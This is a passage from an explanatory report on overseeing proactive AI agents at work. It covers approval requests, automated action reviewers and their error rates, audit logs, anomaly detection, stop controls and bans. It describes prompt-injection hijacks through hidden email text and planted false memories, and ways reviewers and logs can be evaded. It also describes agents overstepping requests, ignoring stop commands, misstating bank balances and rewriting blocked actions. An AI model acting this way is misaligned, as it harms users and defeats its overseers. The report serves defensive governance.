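The agent's explanation may not help the approver much. Suppose Dana's agent had asked her before emailing the client, and had explained that he was waiting for the numbers and that it had found them. She knew he was waiting, so she might well have approved the email without opening the spreadsheet. She would have had a better chance of noticing the mistake if the request had shown the first few rows of the file.

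A proactive agent may also ask for approval at two in the morning. In xAI's Grok Bot, a request from background work expires after 30 minutes and the action does not run, according to xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*. The guide's October copy gave the user only about ten minutes. Treating silence as a refusal is the safe choice, but it leaves much of the overnight work undone. An expired request may still offer a button that allows similar actions in future. An employee who wakes up to several expired requests can easily give the agent this standing permission just to stop more from expiring.

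### How Muse and Grok Bot check an action

Meta's check is called Sentinel. It runs on the same virtual machine as Muse, but Meta separates the two at the system level, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. Accounts by SiliconANGLE in *Meta debuts its 'secure by design' personal AI agent Muse* (2026) and Axios in *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* give roughly these steps:

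1. Muse proposes an action, such as sending an email. It works in an isolated compartment and never sees the real passwords.
2. Sentinel looks for an existing policy that authorises the action. The user can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time.
3. If a policy covers the action, Sentinel lets it through. Otherwise Sentinel blocks it or asks the user.

Purchases have a stricter rule. According to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), Meta says the user must approve each purchase separately, even after saving a payment method. The payment company Stripe then issues a card number that works only once, so Muse never has the user's real card number.

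Tarek Sheasha, a vice president at Meta's superintelligence lab, says the agent "can't override" Sentinel. But Sentinel can enforce only the permissions people have given, which may be broader than they realise, as Matt Robb's may have been. A check on outgoing actions also does little to stop Muse making false statements to its own user, such as the messages about bank balances.

Grok Bot uses a second model, Auto Review, to check risky actions before they run. According to xAI, these include running commands, using connected apps, using the Bot's computer, changing routines, and handing work to other agents. Auto Review can let an action run, deny it, or show the user a card with its details. The user can then allow the action once, always allow it, or deny it. After a denial, the Bot doesn't try again until the user sends another message. Auto Review takes the user's messages into account,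 but it doesn't treat an email or web page as a request from the user.

xAI says Auto Review does not cover some actions, including memory writes and most settings changes. The memory gap matters because Zhang and colleagues' email attack worked by planting a false memory. When the agent later acts on that memory, the action may look like ordinary work.

xAI has also loosened its approach to payments. In the October copy of its guide, the Bot was supposed to hand payment confirmations to the user. By late November, a Bot could use a card saved in its vault without a separate approval for each purchase. xAI advises people who want to approve every payment not to save the card.

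Both products combine fixed rules with judgement:

| Decision | Product | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a purchase goes ahead | Muse | Fixed rule: the user approves each one |
| Whether the user has already authorised an action | Muse | A match with a stored policy |
| Whether to send an email that nobody requested | Grok Bot | Fixed rule: it stays a draft until the user presses "Send" |
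| Whether an unanswered background request runs | Grok Bot | Fixed rule: it expires |
| Whether an action is risky enough to stop | Grok Bot | The reviewing model's judgement |
| Whether an action matches a user's "Ask first" rule | Grok Bot | Probably a model's judgement, because users write these rules in plain words |

An "Ask first" rule (the last row) always stops a matching action, but it is not always a fixed limit. If the rule is "ask before sending anything sensitive", something has to decide what is sensitive. xAI therefore tells customers to use Auto Review alongside least privilege and controls that do not depend on a model.

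### How carefully people read approval requests

When Muse launched in September 2026, Meta executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving reflexively. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March, reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, reports 97%. These rates are consistent with reflexive approval but don't prove it, because a perfectly careful person would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

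In an Anthropic experiment, a research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

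The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, but the testers missed more than four fifths of the dangerous commands even near the start. They were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so people protecting their own files might do better. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing approval requests with an automated reviewer.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested people more like Ines. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Each participant used one of three arrangements.

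| Arrangement | Requests per person | Excess actions blocked | Excess actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model reviews actions and refers some to the person | 10 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The person sets rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The reviewing model referred all seven excess actions to the participants, so a person approved every one that went ahead in that group. Cutting requests from 18 to 10 did not make people stricter, although a session of about 11 minutes is probably too short to cause much fatigue.

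The rules did worst because people avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and then approved most of what the assistant asked about. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked both excess actions involving it without stopping any necessary work, but only 10 of the 35 people in that group chose it. Participants felt about equally in control under all three arrangements, so an employer can't use staff satisfaction to judge whether approval is working.

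The study probably overstates the danger somewhat, because no real money or data was at stake and people may have welcomed some of the extra actions. Participants who had to approve each action evidently used some judgement, since 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

Approval requests can also be impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31, the request did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine whatever the script contains.

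Many people respond to frequent approval requests by turning them off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) found that commercial agents often offer only one alternative to repeated requests, an automated reviewer that users can barely control. Products that learn from past approvals could make matters worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of trust. A product that treated it as trust would grant permissions based on habit or fatigue.

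Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, but only 3% of its individual requests. Some of them probably just wanted the work done differently, so the higher rate doesn't show that they were spotting dangers. But with a plan, users at least understand what they are being asked to approve. A proactive agent could propose a whole task, such as paying four named invoices, and fixed limits could then restrict it to that task.

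### How often automated reviewers are wrong

Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, regardless of how long the session had lasted. By November it was on by default in interactive sessions on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

The reviewer in Claude Code first applies fixed rules that allow actions such as reading files and editing those in the current project. A model then makes a quick yes-or-no decision on every other action, and reasons at more length only about those it has flagged. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic withholds these so that neither the agent nor text on a hostile web page can lead the model to approve something by arguing for it.

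Reviewers do much worse on well-meant actions that go beyond the request. In March, Anthropic tested its reviewer on 52 such actions from its own employees' sessions, and the reviewer missed 17%. With so few examples, the true rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

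OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer, which considers only actions that would go outside Codex's sandbox. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that the reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial examples of overeager behaviour and made Codex stop for a person about 200 times less often. They also found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and do not expect such reviewers to offer guarantees.

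In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues got far worse results in November. They gave Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code 128 tasks, many of them deliberately ambiguous, and recorded what each product's reviewer let through. In an ambiguous task, a user might ask an agent to delete old test files without saying that it should delete only her own.

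| Test | Harmless or authorised actions blocked | Harmful or unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, clearly dangerous commands (Anthropic, August) | Not measured in this experiment | 11% |
| Claude Code, real overeager actions (Anthropic, March) | 0.4% | 17% |
| Codex, artificial overeager actions (Trębacz and colleagues) | 0.9% | 9.7% |
| Claude Code, ambiguous requests (Yang and colleagues) | 37% | 54% |
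| Codex, ambiguous requests (Yang and colleagues) | 10% | 93% |
| Qwen Code, ambiguous requests (Yang and colleagues) | 31% | 80% |
| All three, with the limits stated (Yang and colleagues) | 2–3% | 8–26% |

The rates differ so much mainly because the reviewers had different tasks in each test. A reviewer can recognise a clearly dangerous command from its text. But 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions that Yang and colleagues recorded broke a limit that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. No reviewer can enforce a limit that nobody has stated, and using a stronger model did not reliably help.

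Stating the limits reduced miss rates on the same actions to between 8% and 26%, and the reviewers also blocked less legitimate work. When the researchers reran the tasks with the limits included, none of the agents proposed an unauthorised action in 384 attempts. The samples were small, with only 24 unauthorised actions for Claude Code, and the stated limits were complete, whereas an employer's seldom are. Some errors also remained because reviewers approved poorly authorised actions whose damage would be small or reversible. In one run, Codex's reviewer approved 16 of the 30 medium-risk actions it had rated as poorly authorised, usually for this reason.

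These results are discouraging for proactive agents, because an agent that wakes on a timer has no user request to act on. Claude Code's reviewer treats whatever the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Applying that rule strictly to a proactive agent would block nearly everything useful. Standing limits, such as "prepare payments only to suppliers already on file", give the reviewer rules to enforce. Without them, the reviewer, like the agent, has to infer what the user would have wanted.

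People can learn to ignore even an accurate reviewer. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a day, one of which oversteps, and the reviewer has the error rates that Anthropic measured in March. It would flag about four harmless actions (999 × 0.004) and have an 83% chance of flagging the bad one. Ines would see roughly five false alarms for every real one. If she approved 46% of the bad actions it flagged, as participants did in Yan's study, the two checks would stop only 0.83 × 0.54, or about 45%, of all bad actions. These rates come from different tests, so the result is only an illustration.

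Claude Code reduces this problem by sending most refusals back to the agent, which looks for a safer way to do the work. Claude Code involves the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Returning refusals to the agent also carries a risk. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, watched the agent try another approach, and could not tell whether the agent still respected the limit.

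*Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes judging a command by its effects instead of its text. The system runs the command in a sandbox, reports the effects, and undoes them if the reviewer objects. In one case, a user asked for a database update that also deleted three tables. Claude Code's reviewer allowed the command, but the report of its effects gave enough evidence to block it. The median check took 3.2 seconds. This approach should work well for files and databases, but not for actions that can't be undone, such as emailing a client.

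### Whether to ask more or limit more

xAI advises customers to keep sending, publishing, purchasing, deletion and changes to live systems behind approval. The argument for doing so is that the user often knows something the software doesn't. Dana knew that the client wanted a two-page summary, and no permission system had that information. Approval also leaves a named person responsible for the decision.

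Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent approval requests make people less safe, because frustrated users give the agent full access. OpenAI therefore advises customers who get too many requests to "fix the boundary first", so that routine work can proceed within limits that apply even when nobody is watching. The Australian Signals Directorate's emphasis on reversibility supports the same approach, since users can correct reversible mistakes later.

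The disagreement is partly about whether people would read requests carefully if they received fewer. The evidence is not encouraging, since testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session and Yan's participants were no stricter with ten requests than with 18. Nobody has tested the case that matters most for an office, in which an employee gets one or two requests a day about her own clients and can see exactly what the agent would send. She would probably do better than a tester reading commands in somebody else's code. Until someone tests this, an employer should not let her approval be the only protection against a serious loss.

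Limits on an agent can't replace judgement when a useful action can't be undone. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, even though its own evidence shows that they review routine requests badly.

### Which actions need which check

To compare incidents, Anthropic scored harm from 0 (a reversible change in the user's own workspace) to 10 (permanent damage across a company). It also makes sense to use reversibility and reach to decide in advance how to check an action. The table applies them to five things Ines's or Dana's agent might do, starting with the least serious.

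| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Who is affected | Check if approval comes first | Check if limits come first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply | Yes, by deleting it | Only the user | None | None |
| Edit an internal record | Usually, if the system keeps old versions | Colleagues who rely on the record | The user approves the change | The system saves the old version and locks sensitive fields, such as bank details |
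| Email a client | No | The client, and the firm if the email contains secrets | The user reads the text and opens the attachments | The agent may write only to known contacts and attach only files from that client's folder |
| Pay a supplier | Before release, yes; afterwards, often not | The company and the supplier | The user and a manager approve the payment | The payment system accepts only payees on file, up to a fixed amount, once per invoice |
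| Delete records permanently | Only from a backup | Everyone who needs the records | The user approves a list of what will go | The agent can only archive, and a person deletes later |

How serious an action is depends on the details. A $40 payment to a regular supplier is less serious than an email containing the firm's margins, and moving a file to a recoverable bin is closer to an internal edit than to a permanent deletion. Engineers can therefore make many actions less serious by changing how the system carries them out. Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel a reversible action. For an agent that works at night, the countdown would have to last until someone is awake.

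Limits are enough for drafts and internal edits, where requests for approval would mostly get people used to approving without checking. Permanent deletion is also a simple case, because an office agent seldom needs it. Payments need both limits and approval, because the payment system can verify the payee and the amount but not whether the goods arrived.

Emails to clients are the hardest case. Dana's client was a known contact, so limiting the agent to known contacts would not have stopped the email. Limiting which folders it can use fails if someone saves a confidential file in the wrong one. Grok Bot's rule of keeping unrequested email as a draft is the best default for these messages. Dana would find the draft when she started work, with the spreadsheet attached, but she would still have to open the spreadsheet to check it.

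## What monitoring must record, and how an agent is stopped

Some harmful actions will get past both the limits and the approver. The organisation then has to find out what the agent did and why, and stop it from doing the same thing when the next timer fires. Most security records are poorly suited to this because they were designed for accounts used by people working on the company's own devices.

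### Why existing logs miss agents

Dana's mail server would record that her account sent a client one message with one attachment on Friday morning. The record would be the same if she had sent the email herself. When an agent acts as the user, other systems log its actions as the user's, so their logs give an investigator little evidence of which one acted.

This problem seems to be common. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of organisations can't clearly tell what their agents did from what their people did. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the online survey of 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026 and helped write the questions. The announcement doesn't give the wording of the question, so "clearly" could mean immediately or after a week's investigation.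 The result is believable, though, because 31% of respondents said they let agents operate under employees' identities, and 43% relied on shared service accounts, where one login may cover several programs.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites another survey by the Alliance, with the identity company Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems. The paper uses "attribution gap" to mean properly authenticated actions that nobody can trace to a task a person authorised. With a proactive agent, there may be no such task. An investigator can then at best trace the action to a trigger and a standing instruction, if they were recorded.

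Companies install security software on laptops to monitor which programs run, which files they open and where they connect. This software does not cover an agent that runs in a vendor's cloud, such as a Dot or a Grok Bot. xAI provides no feed from Grok Bot's computers to a customer's device-security system, although enterprise administrators can install their own tools on those computers.

The company still has the sign-in logs of the services the agent uses. By default, Grok Bot's computers connect from a known range of internet addresses, so a sign-in to Dana's account from that range suggests that a Bot was using it. It doesn't prove that the Bot was hers, because all of Grok Bot's customers share the range. Employees can also route a Bot's traffic through their own desktop, which makes it arrive from the same address as their own traffic. Enterprise administrators can switch that option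 off, but it is on by default.

Muse gives a company even less information. Its user can see what it has done and plans to do, but Columbus found no equivalent for an employer in September 2026. Meta's launch documents described no export to a company's security logs, no administrator's console and no connection to tools that detect data leaks, and VentureBeat found none of these in the product. Meta did not respond to VentureBeat's questions before publication.

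Columbus also points out that companies can miss agents connected through an API key, a credential that one program uses to reach another. When an employee clicks "allow" on a consent screen, the service records an OAuth grant, which security tools can list. Pasting in an API key creates no grant, so a tool that watches only grants will miss the connection. The security team would have to check which keys each service has issued and what each key has been used for. To show how little effort a connection takes, VentureBeat had Muse write a row of data to a live Google Sheet, which took nine seconds. The test used a personal account, so it didn't establish whether a company's controls would have detected the connection.

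### What Grok Bot and Claude record

Grok Bot's audit logs cover administration, such as someone creating a Bot or setting up a routine. A separate feature, Action Recording, covers what the Bots do. Both are available only to enterprise customers. Action Recording is off until an administrator turns it on. Cursor keeps the records for 90 days, and a company that wants them for longer has to export them to its own system.

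Cursor's *OpenTelemetry Export Wire Reference* lists fields in the exported events that record who started the work (the user, another Bot or a routine), whether a schedule or an outside event set off the routine, and whether a person or the automated reviewer allowed each action. The events leave out most content, including message text, recipients, file names and the reviewer's reasoning. If a Bot uploaded Dana's spreadsheet to a cloud drive, the event would give the transfer's direction and its size in bytes.

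Analysts could easily misread some of these events:

- When the reviewer refuses to let a Bot send an email, the event for that step can still read "success", because the tool successfully told the model about the refusal. A separate event records the refusal.
- If a routine pauses for approval and then resumes, Cursor writes no summary of that run. The list of runs therefore omits some of those that needed a person's decision.
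- If a user presses "Run now", Cursor records the run as scheduled. Something a person requested then looks like something nobody did.

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain that an auditor who checks a record against a rule can reach one of three results: the agent complied, it broke the rule, or the record is not enough to tell. If a field that the rule depends on is missing throughout, the result is always the third, however many events the system logs. Suppose Dana's firm forbids agents to send cost data to clients. Grok Bot's action events can't show whether a Bot obeyed, because they contain neither the recipient nor the file name. The firm might find out by matching the event's time against its mail server's log, provided the message went through that server.

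Enterprise customers can also export the text of prompts and replies, and the data that passes through some connectors. xAI's *Grok Bot for teams and enterprises* says that this export is off by default too, leaves out the built-in tools, and does not include conversations from before someone turns it on.

Anthropic offers fuller records for Cowork, its agent for office work. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes session transcripts that contain prompts, replies, tool activity and a verified user ID. The beta version does not cover Claude Code on the web or sessions run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic advises administrators to turn recording on before they give anyone access, because they can't recover records of earlier sessions.

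### A record for an act that nobody requested

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log an agent's inputs, tool use and results, as well as how it broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved material affected its decisions. This list is meant for agents in general. For a proactive agent, the most important additions are what started the run and what the agent concluded its user wanted, because there is no user request that shows either.

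Seven fields would cover most of what an investigator needs. The table shows their values for Dana's email, then for the version in which the client's message contained a hidden instruction.

| Field | Honest mistake | Hijack |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Timer, Friday 8:30; no request from Dana | The same |
| Material read | The client's message, a colleague's reply, search results and the spreadsheet | The same, plus a line of white text in the client's message |
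| Inferred goal | Send the client the numbers he is waiting for; based on both messages | Send the client the latest cost spreadsheet; based on the white text |
| Authority relied on | Dana's permission to send mail, and her standing instruction to chase overdue work | The same |
| Action | Email to the client with the spreadsheet attached | The same |
| Reviewer's decision | Allowed automatically, because the client is a known contact | The same |
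| Result | Delivered at 8:34; nobody can recall it | The same |

The mail server's log covers only the action and the result, which are the same whether the agent made a mistake or was hijacked. The two cases differ in what the agent read and what it concluded from it. The firm's next steps depend on which one happened. After a mistake, it would narrow the agent's file access or rewrite the standing instruction. After a hijack, it would also search other mailboxes for the same hidden text and check whether the agent had saved any of it.

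The inferred goal is the least reliable field because it is the model's own account. The record should therefore preserve the material exactly as the model received it, including any white text that a person reading the email would not see. The firm could then rerun the agent in a sandbox, several times with the white text and several times without. If the agent sends the spreadsheet only when the white text is present, the firm has found the cause. Wang and colleagues used much the same method to test the causes of published incidents.

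If the client had lied instead of hiding an instruction, the investigator could use the record to find the false sentence, but someone would still have to ask Dana whether it was true.

The record of what an agent reads must also include its own saved notes and their sources. A false note planted in August could lead to a bad payment in December, after Cursor's 90-day copy of the August events is gone.

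Monitoring should also record refused attempts. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that rewrites an email after a policy check blocks it, then gets a person's approval. An auditor who sees only the approved email can't tell whether the agent corrected a problem or found a way round the rule.

Software outside the agent should write as much of this record as possible. Cursor labels each Grok Bot event to show whether Cursor's servers observed the action or the Bot's computer reported it. It describes the computer's reports as "best-effort", and an attacker who controlled that computer might be able to suppress or falsify them. Nian and colleagues recommend linking entries cryptographically, so that changing one breaks the links after it, and signing them so that an outsider can verify them.

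Good records need not slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues report tests of a system that checked every tool call before it ran and wrote a signed record. This added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond. The system was better at recording which program acted than at tracing the whole chain of agents behind an action. Reconstructing events later is much less dependable. One method hides a statistical signature in each agent's text, but after the researchers removed all the agents' names, it identified the right agent only about 21% to 24% of the time.

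### Whether unusual behaviour gives a bad agent away

A complete record is of little use unless something prompts someone to review it. In insider-threat programmes, the prompt is often behaviour that departs from an employee's baseline. Findlay Whitelaw of Exabeam, which sells this kind of analysis, argues in TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence* that agents need their own baselines. An agent may legitimately contact dozens of services within seconds, so its actions need to be compared with what is normal for that agent. Whitelaw also recommends checking whether a sequence of actions fits the agent's intended purpose.

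This should work reasonably well for an agent with one job. An agent that has entered invoices for six months and then opens a personnel file is worth investigating. But Dana's agent might book travel on Monday, compare contracts on Tuesday and search ten years of client files for a sales pitch on Wednesday. If every new action raises an alert, Dana's security team will get alerts all week. Loosening the baseline until the alerts stop will also make sending a spreadsheet to a known client look normal.

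Baselines also drift. *From Noise to Signal* (2026), a study of anomalies in security logs, warns that statistical methods catch abrupt changes but may become less sensitive to unusual behaviour that persists, because the software starts to count it as normal. An attacker could exploit this by having an agent forward one extra document a day.

Researchers have had more success telling agents from people. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) compared more than 14,000 human browsing sessions with 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated the Chrome browser. Its detector identified every agent session, even when the researchers disguised the agent by replaying real people's mouse movements. *FP-Agent* (2026) found that typing, scrolling and mouse movement reliably distinguished seven browsing agents from humans and from one another, but that the browser's technical details were a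 poor way to distinguish them.

These results could help with attribution, since a web application might be able to tell whether Dana or her agent was clicking. They have limited use for an employer, because the website collects the mouse movements and an agent that works through a connector doesn't make any. Both studies measure whether a detector can recognise an agent's session, but not whether it can tell a hijacked agent from a well-behaved one. The nearest evidence on that is discouraging, since the monitor in Zhang and colleagues' tests missed nearly all the attacks on OpenClaw.

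Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, tested whether a company could find unapproved agents on its Windows laptops. A detector could look for programs that both connect to an outside service and run commands, but it would also flag ordinary software installers. They call two programs "behavioural twins" if they behave identically and only one of them communicates with an AI service. A detector that relies only on behaviour cannot tell the twins apart, so it will either miss the agent or wrongly flag the other program.

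Researchers ran 12 artificial agents, three AI components and nine ordinary workloads on one computer, five times each. Two simple behavioural rules flagged every harmless workload that behaved like an agent. The researchers' own detector, which also identifies the service at the other end of the connection, flagged none of these workloads and found every agent in most of the runs. The test was small, and the researchers accept that a more sophisticated behavioural method, such as one based on timing, might do better.

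Agents that work only now and then were harder to find, and each scan had about a one-in-three chance of catching one. If hourly scans were independent, eight of them would have about a 96% chance of finding such an agent (1 − (2/3)⁸). But the scans may not be independent if the agent runs on a timer. An agent that wakes for a minute at ten and forty minutes past each hour could be idle at every scan on the hour. Installed products also leave files that a scan can find at any time, so the risk of missing an agent is greatest with small home-made ones. The test did not cover agents that run entirely in a vendor's cloud.

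For most organisations, a few fixed alarms would probably be more useful than a general baseline. Ines's agent never has a legitimate reason to open the payroll files, so a single attempt should trigger an alert, regardless of what the agent did last week.

### Stopping an agent

Stopping an agent can mean ending what it is doing now, revoking its access, or reversing what it has done. Doing one of these does not do the others, and an agent that runs on timers can start again by itself.

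| Measure | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| End the current run | The steps the agent has not yet taken | The next timer or email can start a new run |
| Pause timers and other triggers | New runs | The current run, and anyone using a stolen credential |
| Revoke credentials | Further use of those accounts | Use of any credential that nobody listed |
| Reverse the changes | Continuing harm from edits and deletions | Harm from information that has already left |

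A stop control has to act on the program that runs the model, because the model may carry on when someone tells it to stop, as Summer Yue's did. In a company, someone other than the user must also be able to use the control, because the user may be asleep.

On Grok Bot's enterprise plan, an administrator can terminate an employee's cloud computer, but she keeps her access, and her next session starts a new computer with the old disk. Keeping the disk helps investigators, but it also preserves any harmful file that the Bot saved. xAI says that to remove her access, the company must take her off the team or turn Grok Bot off for her group, and must also end her sessions in its sign-in service.

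Customers on the Teams plan have fewer controls. Every member has Grok Bot by default, and administrators have no switch to turn it off. xAI's pages also contradict each other about who can terminate a computer on the enterprise plan. *Grok Bot for teams and enterprises* says a team administrator's rights are not enough, while *Teams and enterprises* says they are. A company should test this before an incident, preferably with whoever is on call at night.

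Revoking access is simplest when the agent has its own identity. If it uses Dana's account, disabling the account locks her out too, just when the firm needs her help. The firm can instead revoke the agent's tokens, but only if it knows which ones exist. A service that checks only a token's expiry date will accept a revoked token until that date, and changing Dana's password may not cancel an API key that she pasted into Muse. Whoever revokes a credential should then try to use it. This test would have shown Cline's developers that they had deleted the wrong token.

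The Cloud Security Alliance's survey suggests that many organisations rely on only some of these measures. The most common way to contain an agent was to disable identities or revoke tokens, at 49%. Another 42% reported shutting down the computing environment where the agent ran, and only 33% reported changing access policies in real time.

Undoing the effects takes longest, and stopping an agent halfway through a task can make this harder. If Ines's agent had submitted three of five payments when somebody stopped it, she would need the record to know which two remained. Restarting the agent without checking could pay the first three suppliers twice, unless the accounting system rejects duplicates.

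Suppose Dana's client phones at 8:50 to ask whether he was meant to see the firm's margins. The firm should first end the current run and pause the timer, because another run is due at nine. It should then suspend the agent's access to mail and files, save the record, and check what else the agent has sent. These steps could take a few minutes if someone has practised them. The firm can't unsend the email, so it can only ask the client to delete the spreadsheet. Before restarting the agent, the firm should remove whatever caused the leak, including any saved note, and run the agent on Dana's thread again in a sandbox.

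### The privacy cost of a good record

A record of everything an agent reads will contain other people's messages. When Muse reminded a Meta employee to answer her sister on Signal, a full record would have included part of a private, encrypted conversation. If her employer had owned the phone and logged its agents, its security staff could have read it, even though the sister didn't work there and had not agreed to any monitoring.

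A list of connected apps would protect the user's privacy but mislead an investigator. It would omit Signal, whose chats Muse read without a direct connection to the app, as Laurente-Ticong explains in *Meta Muse AI Read Signal Chats Through Android and Mac Permissions* (2026).

Grok Bot's action events reveal little about anyone's correspondence, but they can't show what a Bot disclosed. Anthropic's transcripts are much more useful after an incident, but they are also much more intrusive the rest of the time. Automatic redaction only partly solves this. Cursor removes email addresses and text that looks like a known type of credential before it exports conversations, but xAI warns that pattern matching can't recognise every secret or piece of personal data. Even records without message content can reveal sensitive information. Anthropic includes users' email addresses and the paths of connected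 folders in the activity data that companies can export from Cowork, whatever the content setting, and a folder name such as "redundancies" may itself be sensitive.

A large store of transcripts is also an attractive target, since someone who broke into it could read the mail of every employee with an agent.

One reasonable compromise is to separate the two kinds of information. The security team could search the trigger, the action, the reviewer's decision and the result at any time. The material the agent read would stay encrypted, and opening it would require an incident and a second person's agreement. Employees should know about the arrangement. Canale and Soulis's detector is a model for this because it never reads content and shows users a notice they have to acknowledge. Keeping personal accounts and phones away from a work agent would help even more, because the company can't log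 messages the agent never sees.

The firm must also decide how long to keep its records of what the agent reads. Deleting them within weeks protects privacy, but a note planted in the agent's memory may do damage months later. The firm could delete most of the records quickly but keep the source of each saved note for as long as the agent keeps the note.

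## Whether to ban these agents, allow them or supply an approved one

Narrow permissions, approval, logging and stop controls all take staff time, and an organisation could avoid much of that work by banning proactive agents. But some employees will connect agents anyway, and the organisation will have little control over those agents. The choice depends largely on how many people would ignore a ban, and on how much safer an approved agent would be than the ones they would connect themselves.

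### The case for keeping them out for now

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They do not call for a ban, but for an agent that manages someone's inbox, this advice comes close to one. Ines's mailbox contains suppliers' bank details, and a colleague may write to her about sick leave at any time. She can't remove sensitive messages first, because the agent reads new mail while she sleeps.

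The agencies' advice to put reversibility before efficiency is almost as restrictive. Nobody can unsend an email, so an agent that strictly followed it would draft messages but rarely send them. Drafts are useful, but a reactive tool can also write them, with less access and only when someone asks.

The case for waiting is stronger because the safeguards are still improving. The agencies say that immature standards and gaps in security tools add to the risk, and suppliers have only recently filled some of those gaps. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*, administrators have been able to set access to plugins (packages of instructions and connected apps) by role since 8 October 2026. On 16 October OpenAI added controls over what ChatGPT can access in Google Drive, Microsoft Teams and Outlook. Waiting a few months is less convenient, but it reduces the risk that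 a company will disclose information it can't get back.

A company that waits could still let a few specialists experiment with isolated agents and block OpenClaw on everyone else's machine. James Wilson, technology editor of the security news show Risky Business, told Krebs on Security that he isn't comfortable using agents like OpenClaw without isolating them first. His precautions include a virtual machine, a separate network and strict firewall rules. He thinks many people simply install the agent on their laptop.

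The banks and retailers that Reuters found blocking agents have taken a stricter line.

### What a ban can block

Agents reach a company by several routes, and each needs a different control.

| How the agent gets in | What the company can block | What may still get through |
|---|---|---|
| An employee installs OpenClaw on a work laptop | Unapproved programs | A copy that another program installs, as the tampered Cline release did |
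| An employee connects Muse to her work mail | Outside apps' access to work accounts | Work messages that appear in alerts on her own phone |
| The company's ChatGPT contract includes Dots | The permission to use Dots | Access through a role that the administrator overlooked |
| An employee has a Dot on her personal ChatGPT account | Personal ChatGPT workspaces on the company network | Anything she does over her phone's mobile connection |

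Employees can sign up for Muse and connect it to their email and calendars without an administrator's approval, as Human Resources Director's *Meta Muse AI stops sharing feature as corporate leaks exposed* (2026) points out. A company can usually set its mail service to refuse such connections, but Muse could still read phone alerts, which is how it read a Signal message. If employees receive work mail on their own phones, the company should also hide message text in alerts.

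For personal ChatGPT accounts, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* lists Workspace Blocking, which lets a company restrict which workspaces its staff can log in to. This could keep a personal Dot off the office network. It would not stop a Dot that already has access to a work account, because the Dot runs on OpenAI's computers and continues when the employee is offline. The company has to remove that access at the work account.

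### How Dots came to be on by default

For companies with a ChatGPT Enterprise plan, keeping Dots out now requires an administrator to act. The default changed quickly:

| Date | Position for Enterprise customers |
|---|---|
| 29 September 2026 | OpenAI launches Dots, with a beta version that administrators can enable |
| 4 November | A preview for administrators begins; Dots stay off unless an administrator enables them for a role |
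| 18 November | Dots become available to members unless an administrator opts out |
| 14 January 2027 | Billing begins |

OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* confirms the November change, which also applies to eligible education and healthcare workspaces. OpenAI tells customers in regulated fields to check its list of products eligible under HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. Even so, making Dots available by default in a hospital's workspace is hard to reconcile with the agencies' advice to keep agents away from sensitive work.

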